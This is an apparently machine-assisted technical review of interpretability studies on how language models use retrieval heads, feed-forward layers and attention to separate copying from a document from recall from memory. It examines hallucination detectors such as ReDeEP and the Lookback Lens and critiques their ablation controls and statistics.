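The retrieval heads clearly matter for finding the next record. Their effect on the final total is harder to interpret, because masking 6 ordinary heads in Gemma made the total wrong more than half the time. Only 56 of Gemma's heads can attend to the whole text, so 6 is more than a tenth of them.

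The Qwen runs suggest that the heads do more than look up records. With 64 heads masked, the model still found the last record in at least 9 of 10 cases, but it never gave the right total. When control heads were masked instead, it gave the right total in 86.7% of runs. Since the model usually had its complete list by then, the heads may also help it read that list or recognise that it is finished. Other heads may compensate for masked ones. When Shan and colleagues masked a few heads in Qwen, some heads in later layers paid more attention to the next record, although nobody has tested whether this kept the lookups working.

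### How much damage do random heads do?

The appendix to DeCoRe describes an experiment in which Gema and colleagues masked between 10 and 100 retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in steps of 10, and repeated this with several random draws of heads. They scored summaries of XSum articles with factKB, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its article. The correlation between the number of masked heads and this score was −0.93 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random heads.

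A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but not how steeply the line falls, so retrieval heads could still matter more than these figures alone suggest. The scores in the table are more informative. The "±" values give the spread across random draws, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions asked without a document.

| Heads masked | XSum, retrieval | XSum, random | NQ-Swap, retrieval | NQ-Swap, random | TriviaQA, retrieval | TriviaQA, random |
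|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 | 42.9 | 61.4 ± 0.2 | 55.8 | 56.2 ± 0.0 |
| 30 | 29.7 | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 46.5 | 60.7 ± 2.9 | 55.4 | 54.8 ± 0.6 |
| 50 | 26.0 | 32.3 ± 14.7 | 44.8 | 57.2 ± 5.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 ± 1.2 |
| 70 | 24.6 | 27.2 ± 12.8 | 47.0 | 55.0 ± 3.5 | 54.0 | 51.8 ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 28.5 ± 9.3 | 39.0 | 54.7 ± 5.3 | 52.6 | 47.0 ± 5.2 |

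On XSum, masking the first 10 retrieval heads lowers the score by 11 points, compared with 3 for random heads. After that, the gap between the two follows no steady trend. At 50 heads, masking random heads lowers the score about 70% as much as masking retrieval heads. The gap is under 3 points at 70 heads and about 11 at 100. From 30 heads on, the spread between random draws is 9 to 15 points, which is usually larger than the gap. The XSum results are therefore weak evidence that retrieval heads matter more than random ones when dozens of heads are masked.

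The large spread means that some random draws did little harm and others did a great deal, possibly because some included an important head by chance. If the draws came from all 1,024 heads, a set of 100 would contain about 5 of the top 50 retrieval heads on average.

The result is much clearer on NQ-Swap, where the document contains an altered answer. Masking ten retrieval heads lowered the score by nearly 18 points, while masking ten random heads did not lower it. Masking another 90 retrieval heads lowered it by only about 4 more points. Because most of the drop comes from the first ten heads, the retrieval heads' scores fit a straight line poorly and have a weaker correlation (−0.64) than the random heads' scores (−0.94). The correlations therefore wrongly suggest that masking retrieval heads has the smaller effect.

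The best evidence that retrieval heads are special comes from comparing tasks. Gema and colleagues asked NQ-Open questions with and without a supporting document. With the document, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the score by 13.1 points, compared with 3.1 for masking 100 random heads. Without it, masking the retrieval heads lowered the score by 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the random heads. TriviaQA shows the same reversal. A general weakening of the model would not explain why masking retrieval heads does more damage than masking random heads only when there is a document to consult.

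Such damage can easily go unnoticed. In the XSum summaries, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered ROUGE-L, a standard score for overlap with a human-written summary, only from 19.9 to 19.5, while agreement with the article fell by almost two-thirds.

Masking fewer heads makes for cleaner comparisons. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks with records of earlier attempts in the prompt. Masking 10 retrieval heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, or 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, removed much of the benefit of those records. Masking the same number of random heads had little effect.

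Masking random heads as a baseline can itself lower accuracy, even when the mask is fairly small. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied heads that make a model favour whatever its prompt contains, including distractions. Masking 2–4% of all heads, chosen for this effect, lowered accuracy on questions asked without any context by an average of 2.3 points. Random masks of the same size lowered it by 4.1 points.

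### What zeroing adds to the damage

Most of these experiments set a head's output to zero. This removes the information the head was carrying, but it may also put the rest of the network into a state that it never met in training. A head's output on input $x$ can be split into its average over many inputs and the part that varies:

$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zeroing a head's output removes both its average, $\mu_h$, and its input-dependent deviation from that average, $\delta_h(x)$. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, so it removes only $\delta_h(x)$ and keeps $\mu_h$, which later layers were trained with. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean ablation, or substituting the head's output on another input, because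 both keep the model closer to its usual state.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value itself misleads later layers, for instance by making one input look like another. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they search for the constant output $a$ that does the least harm:

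$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_h(x,a)$ is the prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Neither zero nor the best constant carries any information about $x$, so any extra harm from zeroing must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the average output.

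The 11.1% figure can't be applied directly to retrieval heads in larger models, but it suggests that the size of a drop after zeroing is a poor guide to how much information a head carries. Mean ablation is also imperfect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper kept using zeroing, but interpreted large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

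Random controls partly address this problem, because zeroing random heads also puts the model into an unusual state. If that alone caused the failures, zeroing ten random heads should have hurt performance on NQ-Swap about as much as zeroing ten retrieval heads, unless retrieval heads normally have larger outputs. A head that is copying a word may have a large output, while one that attends mostly to an attention sink may output so little that zeroing it changes almost nothing. Shan and colleagues note that their control heads matched the selected heads in layer but not in the size of the disturbance, and ordinary random controls don't match it either.

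Li and colleagues blocked only the retrieval heads' attention paths from the evidence to the question and the answer, leaving the heads otherwise intact. Text retrieval fell from 100% to 20.6%, and image retrieval from 55% to zero. This is good evidence that the heads carry the evidence itself, although the researchers don't report blocking the same paths in other heads.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) shows that the effect of zeroing heads on hallucination depends on which heads are zeroed. It examined five models on cases where the text conflicts with the image. Zeroing one group of heads lowered the hallucination rate, zeroing another raised it, and zeroing the same number of random heads left it close to normal.

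### Heads chosen because they point at the answer

Masking retrieval heads is somewhat circular. Heads are classed as retrieval heads because their attention lands on the word the model is about to write, so we should expect removing them to affect that word. Lin and colleagues' procedure is the extreme case, since it selects the heads at each step using that step's own answer.

The result was not guaranteed, though, because heads chosen by attention alone might have written nothing useful. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiment on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages. They selected heads by the share of attention on the supporting facts, whether or not the next word appeared in those facts. Masking these heads still hurt performance far more than masking fixed or random ones.

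Testing the heads on new material also rules out the possibility that the researchers merely picked heads that suited a few particular prompts. Li and colleagues found that heads selected on texts of 8,000 tokens were just as necessary at more than 100,000 tokens. Masking them at that length reduced image retrieval to zero and text retrieval to 9.1%. The exact list of heads may therefore matter less than the modest overlap between lists suggests.

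Testing on new prompts still leaves it unclear what the heads do. Gema and colleagues included IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing more than 400 words, and gives it no document to search. Masking 10 retrieval heads still lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 70.2% to 62.7%, while masking 10 random heads lowered it only to 68.6%. These heads may help the model use its prompt in general, including the user's instructions, so "retrieval" may be too narrow a name.

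It is also not always possible to match controls by layer. In a version of the counting task where the model wrote a bulleted list, 17 of the 128 selected heads in Qwen were in one layer, which had only 15 other heads to use as controls. Shan and colleagues therefore drew the random heads for that comparison from the whole model. Switching off the selected heads caused 30 percentage points more wrong totals than switching off the random ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 60.

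The controls are most convincing when few heads are masked and the task is a single lookup. In those cases, they rule out the possibility that masking any few heads would have had the same effect, and in the counting study they also rule out depth as the cause. When more heads are masked and answers are longer, masking ordinary heads does so much damage that the scores no longer show whether the model failed to read the document or broke down generally.

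## Can copying from the document be separated from recall from memory?

Researchers can only partly separate copying from recall. Some signals inside a model tend to rise when it draws on the document and others when it draws on memory, and in simple cases researchers can push a model from one to the other. But the signals overlap, because one attention head can both copy and recall, and a feed-forward layer that changes the model's choice of word may be recalling a fact or adjusting a copied one. The most detailed attempt to separate the two is ReDeEP, the hallucination detector that Sun and colleagues built for retrieval-augmented generation.

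### ReDeEP's two scores

The external context score is meant to measure how far the model is using the document. Each attention head gets its own score at each position $n$ of the answer:

1. Look at the head's attention to the document and keep the 10% of document tokens with the largest weights.
2. Average the final-layer vectors of those tokens to get a single vector $e$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $e$ and the final-layer vector at the current position, $x_n^L$.

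$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\|e\|\,\|x_n^L\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the text the head attended to resembles what the model is writing. Unlike the retrieval score, this score can be high for a paraphrase, and it is still meaningful when the model writes a word that isn't in the document.

The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure the use of memory, and each feed-forward layer gets its own. The logit lens gives the word probabilities $p$ just before the layer and $r$ just after it. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which compares each with their average $m$:

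$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{m_w} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w r_w \ln\frac{r_w}{m_w}, \qquad m = \frac{p + r}{2}$$

The score is zero if the layer leaves the probabilities alone, and it grows as they change. ReDeEP then combines the two kinds of score:

$$\mathcal{H}_n = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} \mathcal{P}_n^{l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}$$

Here $A$ is a set of top-ranked copying heads, and $F$ is a set of "Knowledge FFNs", the later feed-forward layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and a higher score suggests hallucination.

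Sun and colleagues call this a regression, but they fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and tuned $\beta$, along with the number of heads and layers, on labelled examples. The best settings varied a lot. On RAGTruth, the token-by-token version used one head and 10 layers in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, so nearly all of that model's layers counted as Knowledge FFNs.

The scores are combined because each source confounds the measurement of the other. A detector that uses only hidden states picks up the document's influence as well as memory's, and one that compares the answer with the document also picks up memory's influence. Combining both scores in one formula is meant to correct for this, but it can do so only if each score mostly measures its own source.

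### One token worked through

Suppose a 30-token document states that a clinic opens at nine, and the model is about to write the opening time. One copying head's top 10% is three tokens. To keep the numbers small, suppose their final-layer vectors are (5, 2), (3, 4) and (1, 6), which average to (3, 4).

In a run where the model is about to write "nine", let the vector at the current position be (4, 3). The head's score is then

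$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.96$$

In another run, the model is about to write "ten" and the vector is (5, 0). The score falls to 15/25, or 0.60.

Now take one feed-forward layer and a vocabulary of three words: "nine", "ten" and "noon". In the bad run, the layer changes their probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and since the two halves of the formula come out equal, the score is

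$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.45} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.45} \approx 0.051$$

In the good run, let the layer change nothing, so that it scores zero. With $\beta = 0.2$, the combined scores are:

- "ten", after the layer switched away from "nine": $0.051 - 0.2 \times 0.60 = -0.069$
- "nine", with no change at the layer: $0 - 0.2 \times 0.96 = -0.192$

The wrong answer gets the higher score, as it should. In a third run, however, the layer corrects a mistake, changing the probabilities from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The model writes "nine", and the layer again scores 0.051, because the divergence doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The combined score is −0.141. By correcting the mistake, the layer has made the faithful answer look more suspect than if the layer had done nothing.

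Averaging also dilutes isolated errors. In a 150-token answer, replacing "nine" with "ten" would raise the overall score by 0.123/150, which is less than 0.001. In real models, the parametric scores are much smaller than in this example. They are multiplied by 100,000 or more in the paper's plots, so they presumably need rescaling before they have much influence on the sum.

### How well the scores track hallucination

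Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama-2-7B's answers in the RAGTruth training set. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because the 1,006 heads are not independent. Every head's score at a given position uses the same vector $x_n^L$. If that vector resembles the document in general, almost any head will score well wherever it attends. Scoring randomly chosen document tokens in the same way would show how much attention contributes to the score.

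The link to copying heads is moderate. Across heads, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap between truthful and hallucinated answers, and at 0.46 with how closely a head's context score tracked truthfulness. Based on the squared correlations, the copying score statistically accounts for about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads in these two measures.

ReDeEP detected hallucinations slightly better than its competitors on RAGTruth. The table gives the AUROC for two versions, one that works token by token and one on chunks of text. It also shows how well each score did alone in the token version.

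| Model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other detector | Context score alone | Parametric score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.695 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.734 | 0.610 |

The best competitor differed between models. For Llama-2-7B it was RAGAS, which breaks an answer into short claims and has GPT-4o-mini check each one against the document. For the other two models it was a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. ReDeEP's better version led by 0.017, 0.015 and 0.043. On a second dataset, Dolly (AC), the chunk version scored 0.795, 0.842 and 0.735, against 0.711, 0.721 and 0.704 for the best alternatives. That is a larger lead than on RAGTruth for the two Llama-2 models, but a smaller one for Llama-3-8B. (Four of the weaker baselines have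 identical results for the two Llama-2 models in every column, to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error in the paper, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the strongest competitor.)

Most of the token version's success comes from the context score. Adding the parametric score improves the AUROC by only 0.009 to 0.019. The gain is larger in the chunk version, at 0.036 to 0.101, but there the context score largely measures whether the answer resembles the document, which is little evidence of how the model produced the answer. This is because the chunk version uses attention to pair each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the document, and then uses a separate embedding model to compute how similar the two chunks are.

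A resemblance score can also miss intrinsic hallucinations. The ultrasound answer, for example, would closely resemble its passage even though it attached the numbers to the wrong claim.

### What the causal test measured

Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect causes by disturbing the components. Scrambling the attention of the top 32 copying heads made truthful answers less likely, and so did multiplying the output of the top five Knowledge FFNs by ten. Both changes reduced that likelihood much more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did.

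The test measured the negative log-likelihood of existing truthful answers, which rises as the model gives those answers a lower probability. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the measure rises from 0.22 to 0.92. It rises by the same amount whether the lost probability goes to an invented fact, a harmless synonym or gibberish. The test therefore doesn't show that the damaged model hallucinated more often. AARF, the steering method built on these scores, comes closer to testing that.

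As in the counting study, the control heads came from the same layers as the selected heads, but scrambling them may not have disturbed the model by the same amount. The copying score favours heads with a large absolute trace. These will often be heads that write strongly, so scrambling them may do more harm whether or not they copy. The tenfold increase in feed-forward output is far outside the normal range. It shows that too much output from these layers is harmful, but not that the much smaller excess seen in real hallucinations causes those hallucinations.

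### Is a change at a feed-forward layer a memory?

The parametric score is treated as a measure of memory because there is evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. But these layers also process information that attention has copied from the document. If a head copies "physician" and the sentence needs a plural, a later feed-forward layer may raise the probability of "physicians", and this increase would be counted as parametric knowledge.

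One result in ReDeEP complicates the memory interpretation. Sun and colleagues picked out questions that the model could answer correctly without the documents. When the documents were supplied, the parametric scores for these questions were lower than for hallucinated answers. The researchers take this as support for their interpretation, since a model given the right document doesn't have to add much from memory. But one would also expect a low score if memory and document agreed, because the feed-forward layers would then have little to change. The score may measure how much the late layers change the output of the earlier ones, whatever the reason.

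Experiments on older models also suggest that remembered answers do not enter mainly through late feed-forward layers. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. They zeroed the output of about five feed-forward layers at a time. Zeroing early layers had a large effect on the answer, while zeroing late layers had little or none. They also applied the logit lens to each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. The attention output decoded to the model's final answer far more often than the feed-forward output did, whether the answer came from memory or from the prompt. Jin and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers add stored information to the word "France", and attention later carries the answer from there to the end of the prompt.

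Attention can do part of the recall. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines a head in GPT-2 small that moves country names to the position where the model writes its answer. When the researchers passed the raw vector for a country through this head's weights, the output pointed to some capital cities. The head can therefore attend to "France" in a document and write "Paris", even if the document gives another capital. An attention-based score could count this as use of the document.

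These results make it risky to equate attention with copying from the document and feed-forward layers with recall from memory. But they come from small models and one-word answers, so they don't show that ReDeEP's parametric score is wrong for Llama's longer responses.

A variant of ReDeEP points towards uncertainty as another explanation. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, kept the formula but replaced both scores with measures of semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, one samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning into clusters $C$, and measures how evenly the probability is spread:

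$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

The entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely meanings and zero for a single meaning, however many wordings it has. Since sampling is slow, Wang trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the entropy from a hidden state. The new context score compares the estimate at the current position with those at the attended document tokens. The new parametric score measures how much the estimate changes across a feed-forward layer.

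| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, SEReDeEP | HalluRAG, ReDeEP | HalluRAG, SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.712 |

The AUROC barely changes for Llama-3 and rises by at most 0.025 for the others. Wang reports accuracy gains of more than 3% over ReDeEP, but the results show gains of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five comparisons and a loss in the sixth. Scores built from uncertainty work about as well as scores meant to measure where the information came from, so perhaps ReDeEP's scores succeed partly because they too reflect uncertainty.

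Wang also tested the scores by adding noise to the attention weights, which made the scores fluctuate, and by zeroing eight randomly chosen feed-forward layers, which lowered them. The scores therefore respond to those components, as their formulas imply they should, but the tests don't show what the components contribute.

### Memory heads and context heads

Another approach is to make the document contradict the model's memory and see which components favour each answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the capital. An answer of "London" must come from the prompt, and "Warsaw" from memory.

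The models answered from memory more often when the country was common in the training data, and less often when the false capital was rare. Larger models also answered from memory more often. To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues converted each head's output into word scores and subtracted the score for one city from the score for the other. They then rescaled the output of single heads. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, multiplying the output of one "memory head" by a negative number raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share from memory from 43% to 4%.

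A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just switching it off, so the head suppresses whatever it would normally support. The result therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but overstates how much it normally contributes. Increasing the memory head's output raised the share of memorized answers to only 50%. Increasing the output of a "context head" raised the share of answers from the prompt by 12 percentage points.

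The memory head was specialized, with weights that mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, answers from the prompt and from memory both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

Jin and colleagues found more general control by removing a group of heads. They measured each head's contribution by replacing the false capital in the prompt with an "unknown" token and recording the head's output. They then put that output into a normal run, with the other heads unchanged, and measured the shift in balance between the prompt's answer and the remembered one. Finally, they zeroed the heads that most favoured the unwanted source. On average across eight models, removing context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the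 prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using capitals also worked for questions about official languages and continents, although the effects were usually smaller. When the models were given real search results, removing heads improved recall of the correct answers by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

Their experiments with blocked attention show why it is hard to tell copying from recall by looking at where a head attends. They stopped the final position of the prompt from attending to selected words in the false statement. When the model had answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. Some of the remembered information was apparently reaching the answer through the words of the document.

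### One head, both jobs

The division into memory heads and context heads holds up less well when the conflict takes a different form. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested a small Gemma model on capitals with three kinds of prompt: no false information, a single false sentence, and a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. The table follows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case. (The paper calls them "context heads", but a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer must have been working against it.)

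| Head removed | Change in probability of the prompt's answer, one false sentence | Same, coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads opposed the prompt's answer in one case and supported it in the other. Li and colleagues also removed whole attention or feed-forward parts to find any whose removal made the remembered answer more likely with all three kinds of prompt. Only six attention parts and one feed-forward part across the model's 26 layers met this test.

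Part of this inconsistency may come from the test. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of only about 0.03, so almost any damage to the model could raise it, and removing nearly any component did. With no false information, the remembered answer was already very likely, and removing nearly any component lowered it. Few components could have passed both tests, even if their roles were fixed.

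Still, Li and colleagues show how one head could hold both roles. They built a two-layer model with one head per layer. The first head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, as in an induction circuit. The second head can use that mark to find and copy a word from the prompt, with attention strength $C_1$ and writing strength $C_3$. It can also attend to the subject of the question and write the memorized answer, with strengths $C_2$ and $C_4$. The model gives the memorized answer if

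$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

With $C_1 = 2$ and the other three equal to 1, the copied word wins 7.4 to 2.7. If $C_4$ rises to 3, the memorized answer wins 8.2 to 7.4, even though the head is the same. Removing the first head stops the second from copying but not from recalling, so removing both as "context heads" would destroy the memory that the removal was meant to bring out.

Something similar may happen in the real model, where removing more heads helped only up to a point. With the coherent paragraph, removing the single best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They save the chosen heads' outputs from an undisturbed first run, then add scaled copies of them during the second. Across six sets of facts, this raised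 the Gemma model's accuracy against coherent false paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for Jin and colleagues' method. When used to favor the document instead, it raised agreement with the altered documents in NQ-Swap from 38.7% to 58.4%, compared with 51.0% for Jin and colleagues' method.

So researchers can shift the balance between the document and memory without having found parts of the model that are used for only one of them. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) similarly concludes from this work that changing a single head may not reliably push a model towards either source.

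### Switching off feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers supply unwanted memories, switching some of them off should make a model follow its document more closely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, chose the layers by how active they were. In each layer, they counted the share of neurons with a positive coefficient:

$$R^l = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } a_j > 0}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

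A layer with coefficients 0.8, 0.02, −0.1 and −0.3 has a ratio of 0.5. The measure treats 0.8 and 0.02 alike, and it doesn't depend on what the active neurons contribute.

In Llama-3-8B, a group of middle-to-late layers was more active for answers labelled unfaithful. To produce these labels, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question several times without a document and kept its most frequent answer if it was consistent enough. They labelled that answer unfaithful if two other models agreed that it contradicted the document. The answers labelled unfaithful were therefore wrong memories given without a document, so they don't show the model being unfaithful to a document it had seen.

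Suppressing the active layers made these wrong answers less likely. But the test compared the result with the intact model, not with a model that had other layers suppressed, and almost any damage will make a particular answer less likely. ReDeEP's causal test did have matched controls, but it covered only truthful answers.

The results for newly written answers are more useful. Huang and colleagues set eight feed-forward layers to zero, fine-tuned the model to rely on the supplied documents over its memory, and tested it on questions it had answered wrongly from memory. The figures are averages over six sets of questions.

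| Version of Llama-3-8B | Gives the document's answer | Gives the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and fine-tuning | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning, with attention suppressed instead | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with random feed-forward layers suppressed | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Suppression alone removed about two-fifths of the remembered answers and made the document's answer more common. This is fairly good evidence that these layers help wrong memories reach the output. The evidence that they do so more than other layers is weaker, because all the controls include fine-tuning, which shrinks the differences to a percentage point or two. Suppressing ten or more layers also sharply reduced the model's use of the document, so some of these layers evidently support that use.

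### Running the model with and without the document

A more direct way to find out what the document contributed is to remove it. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, run the model on each question twice, with and without the document. At every step of the model's written reasoning, they record the most likely next words and the hidden states. They count words that appear in the document as contextual knowledge, and use the most likely words from the run without the document as a proxy for parametric knowledge.

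Long and colleagues used this to study a model they had trained to quote its sources. Training on only 365 examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on FaithEval, a test with counterfactual documents, to 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. The trained model gave more weight to document words than the original did, and did so earlier in its answers. It also gave less weight to words from memory. In two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, the document words stayed roughly where they had been, while the words from memory moved. Long and colleagues infer that training made the model less confident in its memory without changing how it reads the document.

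The maps are weak evidence for that, because a change of position doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell. The word counts are also partly circular. A model trained to quote will use more words from the document, and the method counts all of them as contextual, even those the model would have written anyway.

Among the six models in RAGTruth's question-answering data, those that copied more of their text from the passages had a lower density of hallucinations. But six models is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

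A cleaner comparison keeps the answer $y$ fixed and asks how much more likely the document $c$ makes it, given the question $q$:

$$d(y) = \ln P(y \mid q, c) - \ln P(y \mid q)$$

Huang and colleagues use this difference in their fine-tuning, which rewards the model until $d$ exceeds a set margin. In the clinic example, if "nine" has a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.05 without it, $d$ is about 2.5, and the answer clearly depends on the document. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it, so $d$ is only 0.05, but the model may still have copied the word from the document.

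Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements about a country, one naming the true capital and the other a false one, and the model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Since it already knew these capitals, comparing its answers with and without the statements would suggest that most came from memory. But blocking attention showed that the model was copying the capital from the true statement, rather than drawing the answer from the country's name as it did when the prompt contained only the false statement.

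## Does attention to the source reveal an unsupported answer?

Attention to the source reveals unsupported answers only to some extent. A detector that uses only attention weights can rank unsupported passages above faithful ones better than chance, but this ability weakens on new kinds of text and almost disappears on a new model unless someone refits the detector. The best-known example is the Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues built on the hypothesis that hallucination depends on how much a model attends to the document rather than to its own earlier words. It does not need a second run of the model without the document.

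### The lookback ratio

When the model is about to write token $t$, let $S$ be the total attention that a head gives to the $N$ source tokens, and $G$ the total it gives to the $t-1$ tokens written so far. The head's lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{S/N}{S/N + G/(t-1)}$$

Both terms are averages per token, so the ratio is not the share of attention that goes to the source. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 1,000-token source, 0.2 on the 50 answer tokens written so far, and the rest on the user's instructions. The averages per token are 0.0006 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.0006/0.0046, or about 0.13. The ratio is low even though the source gets three times as much attention as the answer. A head that spread its attention evenly over every token would have a ratio of 0.5.

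The ratio also changes with length, even if the head still divides its attention the same way. In the table, the totals stay at 0.6 and 0.2.

| Source tokens | Answer tokens so far | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.057 |

If a head's attention totals stayed fixed, a longer source would lower the ratio and a longer answer would raise it. But Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth* that the source's total share of attention tends to fall as the answer grows, because there are more tokens to attend to. The net effect will differ between heads. A detector fitted to short news articles could therefore misjudge answers about long reports, even if the model used both kinds of source equally well.

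Attention sinks can also inflate the ratio. Matys and colleagues note that the Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt as source, including the system instructions and the question. If a sink at the start of the prompt received 0.5 of the 0.6 in the example, the ratio would still be 0.13, but leaving out the sink would lower it to about 0.02. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention to sinks in the prompt is not consistently associated with a lower risk of hallucination.

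In Llama-2-7B, each token of an answer comes with 1,024 ratios, one per head. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a stretch of text to get a list $\bar{v}$ of 1,024 numbers, and fit a logistic regression to labelled examples:

$$P(\text{faithful}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per head, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A higher ratio at a head with a positive weight counts as evidence that the text is faithful.

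### How well it finds a model's own errors

Chuang and colleagues studied errors that Llama-2-7B-Chat made without any tampering. They had it summarise 1,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and answer 2,655 real Google questions, each using three documents, of which only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and marked the unsupported words in the others.

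The labels are less certain than they look. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers, but they saw its label before giving their own. Matys and colleagues had an expert label 75 examples, and those labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used GPT-4o to judge Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same two collections and got nearly the opposite result, with 74.4% of summaries and 54.9% of answers correct. The samples and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests error rates depend heavily on the set-up.

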